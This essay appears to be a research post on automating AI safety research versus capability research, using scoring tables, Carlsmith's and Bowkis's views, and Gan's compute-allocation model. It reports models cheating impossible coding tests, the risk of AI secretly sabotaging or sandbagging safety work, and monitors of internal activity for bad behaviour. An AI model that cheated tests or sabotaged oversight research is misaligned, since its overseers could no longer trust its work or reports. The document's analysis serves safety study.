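| Little dependence on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate the work | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk that AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
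| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.5** |

Feedback makes the largest difference. If safety research scored as well on feedback as capability research does, its average would rise to 6.4, which would almost close the gap. Scores vary a lot within each field. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.9, above the 5.4 for improvements to the first stage of training, which depend heavily on computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0.

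The scores are rough judgments that combine one person's ratings with those of several chatbots, after about a week's work. One reader objected that capability research will become harder to automate as models improve. A developer testing whether a model can handle week-long projects may have to wait a week for each result, while many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. If so, safety research could catch up later. METR's finding fits the forecast that capability research speeds up early, but without a matching figure for safety research, it cannot confirm that capability research speeds up first.

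### Why easy-to-check work benefits more

AI learns a task faster when someone can tell whether it has succeeded. A developer training a model to write code can run the code, count the errors, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a system would seize control by giving it the chance, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal activity.

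Some alignment problems do have a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes automated researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each works on a single fault, such as deception or flattery, and standard tests measure whether the fix worked. This kind of research could grow with computing power, and customers would pay for some of it because they dislike these faults too.

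Open-ended work is harder to hand over to AI. Bowkis and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. If people train an AI by rewarding research they approve of, it learns to avoid only the mistakes they notice. Current models already cut corners on difficult work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time.

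A large volume of research can also make people overconfident. Suppose ten studies check a system for a dangerous flaw, and each has a one in five chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. If copies of the same AI model run all ten studies and share a blind spot, the chance could still be one in five. An automated research programme might produce thousands of studies with the same weakness.

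Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks that an AI capable of taking control would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts, so developers should have such a system before it is too late. To use it safely, they would have to meet several conditions:

- People can judge the quality of the research.
- The AI does not secretly sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas.
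- It has enough examples of good alignment research and enough expert feedback to learn from.
- Developers do the tedious work of adapting it to the task.
- The project gets enough computing power, staff, money and time, which probably requires developers to slow down capability research.

Carlsmith would begin with experiments, because scientists have a good record of judging experimental work. Automated researchers could then test ways of checking more theoretical work, such as methods that help people supervise AI or detect sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of supervision can cope with large amounts of overlapping evidence. They disagree with Carlsmith largely about whether success on problems that people can check will carry over to problems they cannot.

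### Eighteen months instead of a full explanation

Time pressure can also change which safety research people do. Amodei once wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI works internally before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully explain how models work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour.

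Lindsey cites the recent incidents and the declining value of written reasoning as reasons for the change. A full account had also proved hard to achieve, so danger was not the only cause. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift towards practical problems where it could measure progress.

Anthropic's team changed direction over about a year, much faster than energy inventors typically responded to prices. So danger can redirect safety research quickly when the researchers work inside the company and see the failures themselves. However, a change in which safety research the team does, does not show that Anthropic gave safety a larger share of its resources.

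Whether the team is right to favour quick results depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Suppose a one-year project would cut the risk by 10 percent, and a five-year project would cut it by 50 percent. The longer project would finish too late to help if the dangerous system arrived in two years, but would be five times as valuable as the shorter one if it arrived in ten. A team should then choose the shorter project only if it thinks the early arrival is more than 80 percent likely.

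Companies already tend to neglect research that takes many years to produce results, and fear of an early catastrophe gives even researchers who care about safety a reason to do the same. If every team makes that choice and dangerous systems arrive later than expected, nobody will have done the slower work. Automated researchers could shorten a five-year project, but a full account of how a model works is harder to check than a monitor, which either catches bad behaviour or misses it.

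### Gan's case for doing safety research early

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan studies when a developer should do its safety research. The developer starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. As in Gan's other scenarios, AI surpasses the top experts after 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe during that time.

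A regulator can then make the developer move computing power from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth of service. Capability research still gets half of the computing power, so progress does not slow.

At the original 5 percent share, safety research halves the danger of a given system about every eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning comes from the developer studying the models its customers use, which needs no computing power of its own. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Tripling the share therefore speeds up learning by only 37 percent.

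Early research is worth more because it reduces all the danger that follows. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. A discovery that halves all later danger removes 50 percent of the total if researchers make it at the start, but only 37.5 percent if they make it at the halfway point, when three quarters of the danger remains. Early research also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

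The table compares four ways to divide the computing power. The last three cost customers the same amount.

| Share of computing power for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the rise in capability, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Better timing alone lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, early safety research reduces it to 14 percent.

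These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan borrows the starting risks, assumes how productive safety research is, and assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. If the danger continues after that point, the probability of catastrophe is above 99 percent with a constant safety share and the same limit on customers' losses.

In Gan's model, the best plan devotes the most computing power to safety while the danger is still low, and the least once it is high. Research that responds to danger does the opposite, so the result is a problem for anyone who expects danger to bring about the necessary research. Even if developers could move their chips to safety research instantly, they would do it too late if they waited for accidents to persuade them. They would need to act on a forecast, or a regulator would have to make them move the chips earlier.

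### Supply without demand

In Gan's model the developer has no goals of its own and does what the regulator tells it. A real developer gives something up whenever it moves chips to safety research. Anthropic says demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available, so every chip it uses for safety research could have served a customer or helped to train a better model. It also says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace, which shows some willingness to make that sacrifice. But a company under pressure from rivals may be less willing just when the danger is growing fastest.

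Automated researchers face the same competition for chips. A developer that can run a million of them still has to decide how many will work on safety, and according to the January forecast, companies have less than half as much incentive to automate safety research as capability research. Because computing power can be moved, a developer no longer has to wait years for new specialists to expand safety research, but it still needs an incentive to do so.

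Computing power can move back just as easily. After the Dust Bowl, seed companies kept working on the damaged crops for decades, perhaps partly because they had already paid to set up the research. A developer that moves chips to safety after an accident makes no lasting investment of this kind, and it can return them to capability research as soon as a rival releases a better model.
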